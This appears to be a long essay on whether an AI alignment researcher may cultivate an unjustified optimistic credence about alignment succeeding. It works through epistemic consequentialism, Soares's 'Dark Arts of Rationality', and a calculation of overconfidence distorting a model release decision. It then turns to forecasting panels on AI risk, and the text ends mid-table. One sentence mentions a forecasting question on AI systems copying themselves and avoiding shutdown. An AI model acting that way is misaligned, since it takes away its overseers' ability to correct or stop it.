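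The second difference looks more promising. To the extent that her extra work makes success more likely, it is evidence, and so the right kind of reason even by Hieronymi's standard. But in the earlier example, that work justified a credence of only 0.201.

The rest of the benefit could equally support the opposite belief. A colleague with the same evidence might work hardest when frightened, and do a quarter more work if her credence were 0.05. Her extra work would serve alignment equally well. If serving alignment justified a credence, one of them should have 0.6 and the other 0.05, although they differ only in temperament. Rinard could accept this, since people with different feet have reason to wear different socks. But if a third colleague asked how likely success is, neither could honestly answer with her own credence.

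In a passage that Logins quotes, Bernard Williams discusses a father who wants to believe that his son is alive, though the son has almost certainly drowned. If the father wants the belief because he wants his son to be alive, hypnosis can't help him, because it would produce the belief without changing whether his son is alive. If he only wants relief from his misery, using hypnosis is coherent, though Williams still calls it deeply irrational. The researcher's case falls between these two. She wants alignment solved, and her belief would contribute a little to that, but it would also misinform her about the thing she cares about.

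Her belief is hard to defend even on pragmatist views. Logins considers a moderate pragmatism that counts benefits as reasons for belief only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Her benefits would not count on this view, because her evidence favors failure by four to one. On Reisner's formula, the benefit of one person doing a quarter more work may fall below the threshold.

Rinard's approach requires adding up all the effects of a belief. Her example is a patient who has about a 20 percent chance of recovery if he believes he will survive and about 5 percent if he does not. He may have few decisions to make that depend on an accurate estimate of his chances. The researcher, however, has to choose projects, and when she had two to choose from, the wrong choice lost her more than her extra work gained. Pragmatists and evidentialists disagree about her belief only if it does more good than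 harm overall, as it did when only one project was open to her.

### Managing one's own mind

In that situation, the two sides could still agree that she should try to acquire the higher credence, especially if the reasons that make a belief rational differ from the reasons to have it, all things considered, as Ziska (2015) argues in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*.

The most respectable way to try is to look for evidence. Kelly points out that a rational person could investigate only those questions on which her current evidence is unwelcome. Her beliefs would always fit her evidence, yet over time they would tend to become more useful to her. The researcher could likewise keep studying alignment in the hope of finding grounds for a credence of 0.6.

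She should not expect this to succeed, however. If she responds correctly to whatever she finds, the average of her possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her present credence of 0.2. Her chance of ever reaching 0.6 is therefore at most 0.2/0.6, or one in three, even if she stops looking as soon as she gets there. If her chance is one in three, her credence must fall to 0 in all the other cases, which would discourage her from working.

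Other methods do not depend on what the evidence turns out to be. Pascal advised the unbeliever to live among believers and imitate them, and Kelly quotes a list by the philosopher William Alston that includes selective attention to favorable evidence, self-suggestion and hypnotism. Using any of these is an action, so ordinary moral questions apply. She should ask who else her overconfidence would endanger, whether colleagues who rely on her judgment would know what she had done to it, and whether she could get the same work done another way, perhaps through shorter projects with visible results.

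She should also consider how long the belief will last. Kelly's convert kept her faith after the despot had made it dangerous. If the researcher talks herself into 0.6 to get through a difficult project, she may still hold that belief after its benefit has ended, when her employer asks her to help judge whether a model is safe to release. By then, she may have trained herself to ignore the evidence that could correct it.

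## The scientist who believes in God to win a grant: trading one false belief for many true ones

The million dollars for believing that Napoleon is alive has nothing to do with truth, so evidentialists can easily deny that it counts in favor of the belief. A benefit that consists of knowledge is harder for them to dismiss. An alignment researcher could argue that her extra confidence keeps her working, that her work uncovers truths about AI systems, and that gaining these truths outweighs having one inaccurate credence. She would be appealing to the value of being right, which evidentialists seem to care about too.

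Epistemic consequentialism looks like the theory she needs. Its proponents judge beliefs, or ways of forming them, by how much accuracy they bring about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* compares them to utilitarians, who rank actions by the pleasure and pain that result. Many hold a view called veritism, which replaces pleasure with true belief and pain with false belief. For credences, the equivalent of true belief is closeness to the truth.

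This approach is appealing partly because it explains why evidence matters. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes a version on which people ought to believe what fits their evidence because that gives them the best chance of reaching the truth. An evidentialist without such an explanation has to treat the duty to follow the evidence as a basic fact. But if people should follow the evidence for the sake of truth, it is unclear why they should keep following it when ignoring it would lead them to more truths.

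### The grant and the dying mathematician

An atheist scientist applies for a large grant from a religious foundation that funds only sincere believers, and he is too bad a liar to fake belief. If he came to believe in God, he would get the money, and his research would give him many true beliefs he would otherwise never have. Most people think this doesn't justify the belief, because his evidence about God hasn't changed. But if every true belief has the same value, he would give up one true belief (assuming he is right about God) to gain hundreds.

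The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the grant case to Richard Fumerton, who published it in 1995. Selim Berker later used a version with an atheist scientist, which Sharadin quotes in *Epistemic Consequentialism*. Roderick Firth had made a similar objection in 1981 with a different story, which Berker also retold. As *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn 2014) reports the story, a brilliant mathematician needs six more months to prove a famous conjecture, but his doctors expect him to die in two. He stubbornly believes that he will recover, and the belief makes him much more likely to live long enough to finish.

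The mathematician is more like the alignment researcher than the grant applicant is. Nobody pays him to believe, and his confidence itself keeps the research going. Even so, it seems wrong to say that the theorems he would go on to prove justify his belief.

The objection also applies to justified beliefs that lead to false ones. Someone might have excellent evidence that he is a good judge of character, yet become so overconfident that he misreads other evidence for years. His belief seems justified despite the errors it causes. A consequentialist who counted every effect might also have to condemn the researcher's accurate credence of 0.2 if it discouraged her from finding things out.

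Some consequentialists avoid these results by ignoring a belief's later effects. In 1967 Isaac Levi proposed that scientists should accept hypotheses according to how likely they are to be true and how informative they are. Levi's theory favors the better hypothesis even if accepting a worse one would get a scientist into a valuable research project. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories restricted consequentialism and notes that philosophers dispute whether they are consequentialist. These theories can't justify the researcher's belief by what she hopes to gain from it, because all of those gains come later.

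### The separateness of propositions

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that the trouble comes from the structure of consequentialism, and compares it to a familiar problem in ethics. A surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, and a utilitarian who adds up the benefits seems bound to approve. John Rawls thought utilitarians make this kind of mistake because they ignore the separateness of persons, treating one person's loss and another's gain as if both happened to the same person.

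According to Berker, epistemic consequentialists similarly ignore the separateness of propositions by letting gains in accuracy about some propositions make up for a loss about another. But whether the scientist should believe in God depends on considerations relevant to God's existence, and no number of discoveries in chemistry can replace them. Berker thinks the grant is one example of a general problem. If a theory avoids one bad trade, critics can usually construct another by finding something else the theory tells people to promote.

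Sharadin doubts that the comparison with persons supports a ban on trade-offs. The patient whose organs the surgeon takes has a life of his own, and the survival of five strangers does not compensate him. A proposition has no interests and cannot be a victim. The scientist's beliefs all belong to him, so he is more like someone who accepts a painful dental visit to avoid worse pain later. If Berker means something else by separateness, he needs to explain why it rules out the trade.

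This weakens Berker's explanation but not the judgment it was meant to explain. Hieronymi's account of belief explains that judgment more simply. The scientist's future discoveries do not bear on whether God exists, so they cannot help him settle that question. Andow (2023), in *Epistemic deontology, epistemic trade-offs, and Kant’s formula of humanity*, instead looks for a principled ban on such trade-offs in rules for belief modeled on Kant's principle that people must never treat humanity merely as a means.

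### Measuring error across several beliefs

To decide whether a trade improves accuracy overall, a consequentialist needs a way to compare errors about different claims. Usually this is done by adding up the squared error, introduced earlier, over all the claims, with a lower total meaning greater accuracy. The total is called the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed such a measure for weather forecasts in 1950. If someone has a credence of 0.8 in a true claim and 0.3 in a false one, her squared errors are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.3² = 0.09, so her total is 0.13.

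The errors are squared because adding up the distances from the truth would reward unwarranted certainty. If a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, the expected distance for a credence *c* is 0.2(1 − *c*) + 0.8*c*, or 0.2 + 0.6*c*. This is smallest when *c* is 0, so a person would do best by being certain that the claim was false. The expected squared error is smallest when *c* is 0.2, which matches the claim's chance of being true. Philosophers call measures with this feature strictly proper.

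Squared error also gives a reason to have credences that fit together. Suppose, using numbers from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that one person has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and 0.3 that it won't, which add up to more than 1. Another person has credences of 0.75 and 0.25. If it rains, the first person's total error is 0.13 and the second's is 0.125. If it stays dry, the totals are 1.13 and 1.125, so the second person is more accurate either way.

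James Joyce generalized this result in 1998 to argue that rational credences obey the laws of probability. Richard Pettigrew and others have since used similar arguments to defend further rules, including rules for responding to evidence. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, describes the approach as combining decision theory with the view that accuracy is what has value. Early versions of the approach assumed that a person's credences do not affect the facts they are about. If they do, she may be able to reduce her total error by adopting a credence she knows is wrong.

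### Emily and the children in the summerhouse

Hilary Greaves presents such a case in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013). Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind, and whether they come out depends on how confident she is that the first child is there. If her credence is *y*, each of them has a 1 − 0.5*y* chance of coming out, so a credence of 1 gives each a 50 percent chance, while a credence of 0 brings them all out. Emily has to choose her credences about all eleven children.

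She does best on the ten by matching her credences to their chances. Her expected squared error on each is then the chance multiplied by 1 minus the chance. Her total depends on *y* as follows:

| Credence that the visible child is there | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Error about the visible child | Expected error about the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
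| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, by Konek and Levinstein, gives Emily's total error as 1 + 3*y* − 1.5*y*², where *y* is her confidence that the child in front of her exists. The error is lowest when *y* is 0, so she minimizes it by being certain that the child does not exist. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe, because Emily gets accurate beliefs about ten other children in return for denying what she can see.

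With *n* children in the summerhouse, honesty has an expected error of *n*/4 and denial an error of 1, so denial reduces expected error only if there are more than four children. The result also depends on how error is measured, but Konek and Levinstein note that critics can construct a similar case for any measure of accuracy.

Unlike the grant case, this one involves no money and no long chain of events. The only benefit is accuracy, and Emily can calculate it exactly. Yet denying that the child is there still seems irrational. The post *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* is more cautious, saying only that the false belief would "supposedly" bring Emily many true ones. A consequentialist who relied on the fact that few people could make themselves deny a child in plain view would be conceding that Emily ought to do so if she could.

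### Accepting the trade

Daniel Singer accepts trades of this kind in "How to Be an Epistemic Consequentialist" (2018). He treats consequentialism as an account of right belief, which he distinguishes from rational and justified belief. Utilitarians make a similar distinction when they say that an action had the best results even though someone did it for terrible reasons. On this approach, Emily's denial could be right without being rational.

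Defenders of this reply still have to explain why the trades seem so wrong. They might say that people who think they have found a false belief worth adopting are usually mistaken, so a strong habit of refusing such trades leads to more true beliefs in the long run. That is plausible in ordinary life, but Greaves's story removes the usual uncertainty, and the refusal still seems to be more than a useful habit.

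The researcher's credence of 0.6 could be right in Singer's sense if it led to enough additional accuracy. But it would not follow that the credence was justified, or that anyone should take it as her honest estimate. An evidentialist could agree with most of this.

### Judging methods instead of single beliefs

Another reply is to judge a belief by the method that produced it. According to reliabilism, the theory of justification that Alvin Goldman introduced in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The dying mathematician clings to his belief against his doctors' advice, and people who do that are often wrong about their health. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn conclude that his belief is unjustified, even if it helps him prove theorems.

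Berker anticipated this answer. He asks us to imagine a world where many people are in the mathematician's position, so that stubbornly expecting to recover regularly leads to many true beliefs. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn reply that only the beliefs a process produces directly count toward its reliability. A person who spots a book on a shelf may read it and learn a great deal, but nobody thinks this makes her eyesight more reliable.

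The restriction is reasonable, but it removes the feature of consequentialism that the researcher wanted to use. Her discoveries would not count in favor of her optimism, just as the contents of the book do not count in favor of good eyesight. Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij later argued in *Is Reliabilism a Form of Consequentialism?* that reliabilism is consequentialist in one sense, but not in the sense that would lead anyone to expect bad trade-offs.

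The scientist might hope to do better by describing her method more favorably. Berker imagines a man who, whenever he considers a whole number, believes that it is not prime. He is right about 92 percent of the first million numbers, and because primes become rarer as numbers get larger, his success rate approaches 100 percent as the range grows. A reliabilist therefore seems committed to saying that he is justified in believing that 7 is not prime. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn accept this, provided he has no information that defeats the belief. If he knows that only 1 and 7 divide 7, and that this makes it prime, he is not justified.

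A researcher who has usually been right to expect success could likewise claim that her optimism is a reliable method. But she has already found that the evidence about alignment supports a 0.2 probability of success. This defeats the more hopeful estimate, just as knowing the divisors of 7 defeats the belief that it is not prime.

Berker's hardest case for reliabilists involves a chess player with the same illness as the mathematician. She has a 90 percent chance of recovering if she believes she will, and a 10 percent chance if she doesn't. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn say that her belief is unjustified if it comes from wishful thinking, which is unreliable in general. But if it comes from a special process that forms only beliefs about her own recovery, that process is reliable, and they think her belief is justified even if she doesn't know why. They compare her to a judge who believes that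 a defendant will be sentenced because the judge is about to sentence him. The alignment researcher can't use this answer, because her confidence raises the field's chance of success only to 0.201, so even a process that formed only hopeful beliefs about alignment would usually produce false ones.

### Fitting the world and changing it

Konek and Levinstein keep accuracy as the fundamental value but deny that Emily should take the bribe. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list is meant to guide his shopping, so if it says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her notes, because they are meant to record what he buys.

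Konek and Levinstein think beliefs, like the detective's notes, are good to the extent that they fit the world, not because they change the world in ways that make the believer more accurate. But adopting a belief is an action, and an action is good to the extent that it brings about what the person wants. If Emily wants only accuracy, her best action is to deny that the child is there, but the resulting credences are irrational.

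The credences that best fit Emily's present situation would make her less accurate if she adopted them. She has denied that the child is there, so all ten others will come out, and her total error is 1. She can see that credences of 1 for all eleven children would fit this situation perfectly. But if she switched to them, each of the ten would have only a 50 percent chance of coming out, and her expected error would rise to 5. If she then lowered her credences about the ten to 0.5, her expected error would still be 2.5.

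This account has a technical weakness. Someone with Emily's dishonest credences is certain about all eleven children, so by the usual calculation she would expect her error to be zero. To explain why she should disapprove of her credences, Konek and Levinstein add a rule that when they conflict with the known chances, she must use the chances to estimate accuracy. They admit the rule is not fully general, because one could design a case that rewards her for being wrong about the chances themselves.

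Critics may also ask why someone who values accuracy should ignore an effective way to get more of it. Konek and Levinstein can reply, much as Kelly did about practical benefits, that it may be sensible to bring about the belief without that making the belief rational. Joyce's early work fits this reply, since he compares credences by their accuracy when they are held and ignores what they later cause.

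They also discuss a man about to jump across a chasm, whose chance of success always equals his confidence that he will succeed. Any credence he has will match his chance, so their standard permits every credence. As with James's climber, accuracy gives him no more reason to be certain of success than certain of failure, because his expected error is zero either way.

By the same standard, a researcher who adopted 0.6 should regard 0.201 as a better estimate than her own, even if adopting 0.6 was the most useful thing she could have done for the sake of truth.

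### Whether more research means more truth

All of this assumes that the researcher's optimism would make her beliefs more accurate overall. Moving from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.16 to her expected squared error. Suppose her extra work lets her answer one more research question a year. She begins each question with a credence of 0.5 in some claim, for which the expected error is 0.25. After her experiments, she has a credence of 0.9 in the answer they favor, and such answers are correct 90 percent of the time. Her expected error on the question is now 0.09, a reduction of 0.16, which equals the error her optimism added. If she answers another extra question in a second year, her beliefs will be more accurate overall than if she had stayed at 0.2.

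This calculation may understate the loss of accuracy because it treats her optimism as an isolated error. Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed is also likely to be more confident that current methods will work on stronger models, that tests will catch deception and that developers will have enough time. If five related credences also rise 0.4 above what her evidence supports, the total loss is 0.96, and she needs six additional answers to make up for it. A measure that gave more weight to important claims could increase the loss further.

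Her optimism may also affect how she interprets her experiments. Suppose she still ends up with a credence of 0.9 in each answer, but only 70 percent of them are correct. Her expected error is then 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is no better than before she did the experiments. If she misreads her other results in the same way, she also loses the accuracy she would have gained on the first four questions.

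The grant applicant faces less danger of this kind, because his new belief in God need not affect how he reads a chemical analysis, whereas the researcher's inflated credence is about the subject she studies. The mathematician faces even less, because other people can check his proof line by line, however unreasonable his hopes of recovery were.

Other people will also come to believe many of the truths she helps to discover. The accuracy scores in Emily's case apply to one person's credences, and a paper raises a person's score only if they read it and become more accurate. Colleagues who know about her optimism may need to repeat her experiments before accepting her results, and the time this takes offsets some of the gain. Those who don't know may trust her too much. More research output is therefore a gain in truth only if her results are sound, or if other people can find the errors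 with no more effort than she has saved.

Individual bias can sometimes benefit science as a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Miriam Solomon's argument that geologists' biases helped the field discover plate tectonics by leading them to work on different theories. Overconfidence could help alignment in the same way if it kept people working on neglected approaches. But a general belief that alignment is tractable does not favor neglected approaches over popular ones. Solomon's argument is also about how a community succeeds, so it doesn't show that a geologist's belief was justified, even if his bias was useful.

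Someone who cares about truth also has a more direct reason to do the research. The philosopher Graham Oddie showed in 1997 that, on any proper measure of accuracy, a person who plans to update correctly can never expect new evidence to make her less accurate. The researcher, for example, expects her experiment to reduce her error on the question from 0.25 to 0.09. That gain is the same whether she puts the chance of solving alignment at 0.2 or 0.6, so she doesn't need the higher credence to see that the experiment is worth doing for the sake of knowledge.

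## A researcher who cultivated false beliefs to work harder on AI risk

People do not always do an experiment they know is worth doing. Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, tried to overcome this problem by cultivating beliefs he thought were false or overstated. He described his method in *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014).

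The belief that helped his work most was that dangerous AI was about 15 years away. He made himself feel this was true, although his considered estimate was far less definite. His example, like that of the imagined colleague who works hardest when frightened, shows that a false belief can be useful even if it is grim.

### The compartments and the fifteen-year timer

Soares starts from the fact that people do not directly control their motivation. In his example, a young woman who wants to be a rock star has to write good music, but she practices half-heartedly as long as music is only a means to fame. If she comes to love it for its own sake, she spends every free hour on it and her songs improve. Her desire for fame therefore gives her a reason to change what she wants. This technique requires no false belief, and Soares had seldom used it. He described it to introduce two other techniques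 that do require false beliefs.

One of Soares's methods was to keep a false belief in a mental compartment and enter it when he needed extra motivation. He thought it moderately likely that he could eventually understand any idea another human had understood. Inside the compartment he treated this as certain, which helped him when technical material was far over his head. He also told himself that his willpower never ran out. He knew that it did, but the thought kept him from treating the first sign of tiredness as an excuse to stop studying. This worked better for him than telling himself that his willpower had not run out yet.

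Soares said he never fully believed these things and only acted as if he did. An evidentialist can object to this only to the extent that it affects Soares's conclusions as well as how hard he works.

Soares's other technique was to make himself fully believe, at an intuitive level, something he explicitly rejected. His gut feeling was that "unfriendly AI", meaning advanced AI hostile to human interests, would very probably arrive within 20 years, and he worked best when he felt a fixed 15-year countdown. On reflection, he thought the timeline was a matter of decades, with wide margins of error. He also took other possible catastrophes seriously and thought there was some chance that nothing dramatic would happen in his lifetime.

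His reason was specialization. Suppose the world has ten serious problems, and the best division of effort gives 30 percent to problem A, 25 percent to problem B, 10 percent to a third and 5 percent to each of the rest. Specialists get more done, so it is better for 30 percent of researchers to work on A full time than for every researcher to spend 30 percent of her time on it. But someone who has chosen A may feel it is hardly more important than B, and the other problems will keep distracting her. Soares thought the countdown gave him the single-mindedness the division of labor required. He also thought it corrected for how weakly people respond to distant and uncertain dangers, even large ones.

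This is a good argument for working on one problem as if it were the only one. It isn't evidence about when AI will arrive, because a researcher who had chosen problem B could use the same argument to feel that B was 15 years from disaster. Fifteen years from early 2014 is early 2029, so the countdown may prove roughly right, but it would be right by luck, as Clifford's ship-owner was in the case where his ship arrived safely.

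### Safeguards, a wrestler's objection and a retraction

Soares warned readers to keep checking the beliefs in their compartments against what they really thought, and to keep those beliefs from spreading beyond the compartments. He advised trying this only if they were sure of their goals and of which beliefs were real and which were cultivated. He did not recommend the gut-level version, because it could cause guilt and intense stress, and because a tired or distracted person would act on the false belief by default. He used it himself because he was in a good state of mind and felt confident that he could back out.

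Soares also invited anyone who could get the same benefits honestly to do so. In the comments on *Dark Arts of Rationality*, one reader claimed he could. His wrestling coach used to insist that nobody wins without believing he will. The reader thought such a belief would collapse as soon as a match went badly, so he accepted that he might well lose, concentrated on winning anyway, and won a few matches that nobody thought he could. He added that people who call a belief "false but useful" stop asking questions too early, and should ask why it is useful and whether a true belief would work better. Soares replied that compartmentalizing let him reach a state of mind he could not reach otherwise, and that this had little to do with fear of failure.

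In a note later added to the top of the essay, he disclaims it and blames his earlier self for lacking the skill to keep what was good in the method and discard the rest. He now writes that readers can have all the benefits "without once compromising [their] epistemics".

### The swimmer with a 17 percent chance

In *conviction without self deception*, Soares describes two swimmers waiting to start a ten-person race. One knows from past results that she has a 17 percent chance of winning. The other has ignored the odds and psyched himself up until he is certain he will win. Most people would expect him to push harder and her to lose heart if she fell behind.

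The second swimmer's excitement, narrow focus and sense of certainty are feelings, not predictions of how the race will end, so the first swimmer can have them too and still put her chance of winning at 17 percent. Soares therefore rejects both the conclusion that accuracy is for people who care more about truth than about winning races and the conclusion that a swimmer should give it up whenever it slows her down.

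His practical advice is modest. When he starts to feel hope or conviction, he does not suppress it by reminding himself that he will probably fail, because a low chance of success is not a reason against having the feeling. He acknowledges that the method varies a lot between people and feelings.

Starek and Keating (1991), in *Self-Deception and Its Relationship to Success in Competition*, studied 40 members of a college swimming team. They asked the swimmers 20 uncomfortable questions, such as whether they had ever doubted their sexual adequacy, and counted strong denials as self-deception. They also showed each swimmer two words at once, one to each eye (for example, "lose" and "nose"), and recorded which one the swimmer reported seeing. The swimmers who qualified for the Eastern Seaboard championships made more strong denials and reported seeing fewer of the unpleasant words.

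These results give some support to the case for false confidence, but Starek and Keating point out that success may have led to self-deception instead of the other way round. They also did not measure how the swimmers rated their own chances, so the better swimmers may have had what Soares recommends: an accurate view of the odds and a mind that does not dwell on losing.

A race is an easy case, because it is over in minutes and the swimmer has little to decide except how hard to swim. A researcher has to decide every few weeks whether her approach is still worth pursuing, and strong conviction could make it harder to see that it is failing. Soares supports his method mainly with his own experience, so nobody knows how many people could use it for years at a time. But if the discouraged researcher can work with conviction at a credence of 0.2, her extra quarter of work no longer counts in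 favor of 0.6. (When people urge her to "believe in" her project, they may be asking for no more than this.)

### What a useful false belief can damage

A false belief tends to affect more than the task someone adopted it for. *Don't Believe Wrong Things* (2018) describes a man who thought everyone should hold at least one conspiracy theory and talked himself into doubting the moon landing. He may never have fully believed the theory, but he became less likely to dismiss other things that moon-landing skeptics told him. Those further beliefs can then seem to confirm the original one.

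Soares's countdown could have spread to his other decisions in the same way. Suppose a line of research needs 20 years, and his considered estimate gives it a 60 percent chance of finishing before dangerous AI arrives. If the countdown were right, it would have no chance, so he would drop it if he followed his gut. He could override his gut by stopping to think, but only when he remembered to.

False beliefs may also weaken the habit of checking. A few months after Soares's essay appeared on the online forum LessWrong, another writer there explained why she had given up deliberate doublethink. She used to convince herself that her appointments were earlier than they were. If her flight left at 2:30, she believed it left at 2:00 and hid the memory of the real time from herself. This stopped her from being late. But for months she had also denied resenting her boyfriend's requests, and she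 noticed the resentment only after she stopped practicing doublethink.

She thought the two were connected. A person has only a moment to notice that something does not fit, and will often miss it if she spends that moment wondering whether noticing would be useful. After she stopped cultivating false beliefs, she caught such discrepancies several times a day instead of a couple of times a week. She had also started looking for them on purpose, so it is unclear how much of the change came from giving up false beliefs. Soares replied that many people he knew reasoned better than he did but lacked stamina, though he was not sure that his techniques explained his own productivity.

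Each may be right about different people. Her objection is especially strong for alignment researchers, because much of their work is noticing when a model's behavior does not fit the reassuring explanation.

A cultivated belief can mislead colleagues as well. When they ask a researcher how much time is left, she can give either her cultivated countdown or her considered estimate. If she gives the countdown, those who trust her will shorten their own estimates, and she may later mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. She can resolve to always give the considered estimate, but a constant feeling that time is short will still influence which papers she recommends and how urgently she asks for help.

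Soares relied on checking his cultivated beliefs against his real ones, but the cultivated beliefs might already have influenced the judgment he used to do it. *Don't Believe Wrong Things* illustrates the problem with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less opposed to murder. The change seems too small to matter, but it makes him slightly more willing to take the next pill, and he may keep taking them until he becomes a killer. Likewise, a person needs good judgment to tell when a false belief is worth having, and adopting one may weaken that judgment.

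The comparison is exaggerated, since a false belief about a deadline need not impair a person's judgment about everything else. Soares could state his considered estimate alongside the countdown, and he eventually gave up the method. But he could not tell by introspection how far the countdown had already shifted that estimate. To help detect such a shift, a researcher could write down her estimate and her reasons before cultivating the belief, and give them to a colleague who would question her about any later change.

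Even her honest estimate may be biased. A former researcher on cognitive bias recently argued on LessWrong that motivated reasoning distorts views about alignment on every side. Wanting a bright future gives people a motive to be optimistic, while belonging to a pessimistic group or taking pride in facing hard truths gives them a motive to expect disaster. Such motives can affect how people frame a question, which evidence they look for, how they weigh it, what they remember and whom they trust, so small biases can add up to a large one.

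For example, suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. If a researcher gives the hopeful side 10 percent too much weight at each of those five stages, her odds rise by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, and her credence becomes 0.29. An equal bias toward gloom would lower it to 0.13. If she then adds a deliberate bias, she does not know how far her credence already is from what the evidence supports. If she defends the extra hope as a correction for the field's gloom and has evidence that the gloom is a bias, she can revise her estimate on that evidence, and the usefulness of hope is irrelevant.

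### When confidence spreads to a release decision

We can compare the benefit of false confidence with the harm it does if it spreads. Suppose, as in the more generous example of James's climber, that raising a researcher's credence from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.24. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, her added confidence is worth 0.04.

Now suppose she also decides whether to release a system, and the chance that it is aligned is also 0.24. Releasing it is worth +1 if it is aligned and −1 if it is not, and holding it back is worth 0. At a credence of 0.6, she expects a release to be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so she releases it. The actual expected value is 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52. With an accurate credence, she would have held the system back.

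Let *s* be the probability that her confidence spreads from her work to this decision. If it does not spread, she gains 0.04. If it does, the result is −0.52, a figure that already includes the benefit of her extra work because it uses a chance of 0.24 instead of 0.20. The expected effect of her confidence is therefore

0.04(1 − *s*) − 0.52*s* = 0.04 − 0.56*s*.

This is positive only if *s* is below 0.04/0.56, or about 7 percent, so Soares's safeguards would have to contain the belief more than about 93 percent of the time.

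The limit depends on the assumptions. If her extra work kept its full value even after a bad release, the limit would be nearly 8 percent. If a bad release also deprived the field of the 0.2 it could have expected from continuing its work, the limit would be about 5 percent. The stakes matter too, because false confidence does harm in decisions where it is large enough to change what the person does. If a good release and a bad one matter equally, she should release at any credence above 0.5, and 0.6 is just above that. If a bad release were worth −10, she would need a credence above 0.91, so she would hold back even at 0.6.

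The gain of 0.04 is the most generous assumption. If the gain is instead 0.001, the earlier figure for a single researcher, the bad release is worth −0.598, and the limit on *s* falls to about 1 in 600.

A defender of useful false beliefs can reply that most researchers have no say over releases. Suppose that when a researcher's confidence affects her advice, the advice changes the company's decision only one time in 20. Even if her confidence were certain to affect her advice, it would cause a bad release only 5 percent of the time. That is below the 7 percent limit, so her confidence would do more good than harm. This reply is fair, but it too relies on the generous gain. With a gain of 0.001, her confidence does more good than harm only if it has less than about a 3 percent chance of affecting her advice. Her confidence could also distort other decisions, such as which projects she chooses.

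A grim belief like Soares's would do less harm in this decision. Someone who feels that disaster is near will probably hold the system back, and at worst will miss out on the benefits of a safe one. The same belief could be just as dangerous in other decisions, for instance if she backed a reckless plan because she felt there was no time for a careful one.

The false belief also has to do better than the swimmer's method. Suppose working with conviction at an honest credence of 0.2 gives the researcher half the benefit, or 0.02, without affecting the release decision. The false belief is then the better choice only if *s* is below about 3.6 percent. If conviction gives her the whole benefit, as Soares now thinks it can, the false belief has no advantage even if it never spreads.

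## Forecasters who shared their evidence and still disagreed about AI risk

The calculations so far have assumed that the researcher's evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.2. If it permitted any credence from 0.1 to 0.3, she could be somewhat more hopeful without going beyond her evidence. Philosophers who think evidence can permit a range of credences often point to well-informed people who still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and evaluate predictions, arranged for such people to discuss the danger from AI at length in April and May 2023.

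### Eight weeks of discussion

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of 11 people. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. The skeptical group had two experts and nine superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Both groups read background material, made forecasts and discussed them online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

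The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that humanity dies out or collapses without recovering. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap well. Different expectations about the next few years do not explain it well either. The participants searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected the answer to a top question to close only about 5 percent of the gap. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

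The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically important thinking by 2100, and they gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years (30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned). But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events. The median skeptic expected this in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

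Such stubbornness is fairly common in organized disagreements. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

These forecasts estimate the risk from AI, not how tractable alignment is. A skeptic might think alignment is very hard but also expect that it would be hard for an AI to kill everyone. Still, the questions that mattered most to the concerned group were mainly about alignment and alignment research, so the two subjects overlap.

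### What later panels have found

The 2023 figures are now history, and the Institute has since asked larger panels about a broader kind of disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, reports its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 percent and experts at 12 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates from a different panel of experts, surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares that panel with four leading AI models, whose median forecasts date from 10 September. The estimates are:

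| Source of the estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
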